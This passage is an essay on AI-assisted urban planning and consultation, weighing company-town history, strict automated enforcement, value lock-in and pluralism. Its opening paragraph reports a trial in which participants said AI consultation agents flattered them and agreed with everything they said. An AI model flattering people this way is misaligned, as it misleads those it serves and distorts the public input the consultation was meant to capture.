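AI could make consultation cheaper. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) describes a trial in which people discussed an urban plan with two AI agents, one meant to help them understand it and the other to help them reflect. Eight participants, or 4 per cent, said unprompted that the agents tended to flatter or agree with them. One wrote that language models "simply agree with everything you say". The proposal was uncontroversial, so the trial couldn't show how the agents would handle a serious dispute.

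Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public bodies filter out the most important objections when they record consultations. They studied 22 documents about a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police camera programme in Detroit, and Oakland's law on surveillance technology. Attendance counts and suggestions for improvement fit easily into official reports, but a demand not to use the technology at all usually doesn't. They call this the legibility trap. Detroit fully documented its public engagement but changed nothing. Oakland did somewhat better because its law gave residents some power over purchases.

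A language model could fix part of this problem, since it can record "don't build it" as easily as "add more benches". But officials can hear objections and still go ahead, as the minister did when he told a hostile crowd that Stevenage would be built. People can also mistake being heard for having influence over the decision. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) suggests that people who help design an AI agent to represent their preferences may trust it too much.

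### Would a more competent planner answer Ely?

Richard Ely objected to the Pullman company's power over its tenants even though he thought their houses were good. A better AI planner would not answer that objection, because it would improve the plan without giving residents more power. Greater competence might even make the problem worse, because residents have less reason to keep control over a system that is usually right. Jane Addams's complaint that Pullman's workers never got practice in running things together would then apply to more and more of life. Residents who will never have a say over their street also have little reason to learn how it drains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly warn that centralised control can weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills.

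Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, consider some uses of AI troubling because they work "too well". They imagine a government that uses AI to adjust taxes to reduce inequality. They think this could work, but worry that it would exclude other political values, such as a preference for lower taxes, and weaken people's sense that they govern themselves.

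These failures also support the best argument on the other side, made by the philosophers Sparks and Jayaram. People have to please an official when they depend on that official's discretion, but not when software applies a published rule to everyone. Pullman's managers needed no reason to end a lease, so a tenant would have been much freer under a program that could evict people only for three months' unpaid rent.

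This is right, but the tenant would still depend on whoever could change "three months" to "one". Mökander and Schroeder see an advantage here, because a government has to state its goals explicitly before a computer can pursue them, so voters can argue about those goals. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues at greater length that AI could help the public take part in government and hold officials to account.

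It also matters whom a competent AI works for. Even an executive who had helped plan Celebration misdescribed its covenants, but an AI assistant working for buyers could have quickly explained how long Disney would keep its veto. AI can reduce the kinds of dependence that come from not understanding the rules or not being able to afford a lawyer.

### Cheap enforcement and easy revision

Residents repaired many earlier plans by moving shop doors, walling in terraces and connecting themselves to the electricity supply. They could do much of this only because nobody strictly enforced the rules.

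AI could close that gap. Suppose a town of 5,000 homes forbids sheds in front gardens. Inspecting every home once a year would cost $500,000 at $100 a visit, so the town doesn't do it, and people who need a shed build one. If software can check an aerial photograph of each home for 10 cents, checking them all costs $500. Residents then have to obey a rule they could safely ignore before, although nobody has voted to make it stricter.

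A system that stopped every breach would also deprive the town of information. At Quinta Monroy, most households built beyond the architects' limits, a strong sign that the homes were too small. Strict enforcement would have hidden this. But some of those extensions blocked neighbours' light, so lax enforcement can also harm residents. A sensible system might enforce the rules that protect neighbours, count breaches of the others, and treat any rule that most people break as one to reconsider.

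Defenders of AI can fairly say that software is easier to change than buildings. It took Singapore decades to alter lifts that stopped at only some floors, but a town could change an AI system's settings overnight. The effects of the earlier settings may last longer, though. A café that closed after the software steered customers away for a year wouldn't reopen just because the town changed the settings back.

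Li cites the economic idea of quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose replacing all of a town's shops with deliveries has a 60 per cent chance of saving $2 million a year and a 40 per cent chance of losing $2 million a year, and the shops can't be brought back. Going ahead at once is worth an average of $0.4 million a year. Trying it in one district first, and extending it only if it works, is worth an average of $1.2 million a year once the trial is over. Li says systems built to maximise expected value tend to commit too early. But a good AI planner could do this calculation as easily as anyone, and might be willing to wait longer for results than a mayor with three years in office.

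Residents also need to know what they are correcting. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) compare machine learning with the bureaucracies Scott studied. They accept that algorithms throw away less information, because their categories can be very narrow and change with people's behaviour. But people often don't know which category they are in. American lenders once refused loans to whole Black neighbourhoods, which anyone could see on a map and protest against. When lenders moved to individual credit scores, the people who lost out found it harder to identify each other and organise. The algorithm then adjusts to their behaviour even though nobody has complained.

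In *High-Tech Modernism*, a response to the essay, Janeway (2023) says the theory seems to fit mainly rich and fairly liberal countries and should take more account of machine learning's limits. In *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell describes Scott's work as "a fountain of useful comparisons" between Silicon Valley and earlier grand schemes, which is a more modest claim than that the disasters Scott described will happen again.

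### Personal plans, scale and advice

Another difference is that an AI system could plan different meals, working hours and evenings for each household, whereas Ford served everyone the same oatmeal. This removes much of the objection to uniform plans. It doesn't help with things people have to share, such as a courtyard, a school timetable or a noisy street, where one family's plan may spoil another's.

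AI systems could also operate on a far larger scale. Suppose 500 towns each have their own planner, and each planner has a 10 per cent chance of making the same serious mistake. About 50 towns will be damaged, and they can learn what went wrong by comparing themselves with the other 450. If all 500 use one AI system with the same chance of error, the expected number of damaged towns is still 50, but either all 500 will be damaged or none will. If all are damaged, there will be no undamaged town left for comparison.

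Many AI systems would influence people through advice rather than rules. Ignoring a suggestion is much easier than moving out of a company town, so Ely's objection applies only weakly to an assistant that a household chose and can replace. It applies more strongly if the household's employer, school and landlord all follow the same system's advice, because ignoring it then has consequences. Advice is also harder to resist collectively, since people are less likely to organise a protest against separate suggestions to stay in than against a curfew that affects everyone at once.

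The warning from designed settlements is therefore strongest for an AI system that one owner controls, that residents can't refuse, and that enforces its own plan. It is much weaker for competing advisers that people can ignore.

### Keeping several ways of life open

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no single society could be best for everyone, illustrating the point with a list of people as different as Socrates, the Buddha and Henry Ford. He preferred a framework in which people could form many kinds of community and leave those they disliked. Bad designs would lose their members, so nobody would need to know in advance which design was best.

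William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), applies a similar idea to the very long term. He worries that advanced AI could let one group lock in its values, including its mistakes, for a very long time. He wants a "morally exploratory world" with many experiments in how to live and fairly free migration between them. One difficulty he sees is that the world might have to lock in some institutions, such as the right to leave, to stop anyone from locking in everything else. Migration is also an imperfect measure of how good a society is, since people may move to a rich society they don't otherwise admire.

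Drago, who writes on AI and the economy, makes a more practical case for variety. He describes markets as human systems that are already superintelligent in a narrow sense, because they combine the efforts of many people with different goals and so outperform a single planner. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) wants to run data, computing power and AI models on principles similar to those the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in villages that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation for generations. In the cases that lasted, most people affected by the rules could help change them.

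Defenders of AI planning can reasonably reply that separate communities can pollute each other's rivers, and that some mistreat their own members, including children who never chose to join. One coordinating system might prevent more of these harms than a thousand independent ones, and its defenders don't necessarily want everyone to live alike. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom the Cosmos Institute quotes, thinks AI "can embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans".

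Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute propose a system between a market and a plan, in which competing AI intermediaries would represent groups of consumers and pay suppliers for the good they did, not for hours or subscriptions. A care company, for instance, might earn more if its clients were less isolated. The Cosmos Institute objects that people would then have to choose between rival theories of their own good, and doubts that this would be clearly better than choosing between rival products. But people already make similar choices when they pick a school or a church, and they can switch later if another one will accept them.
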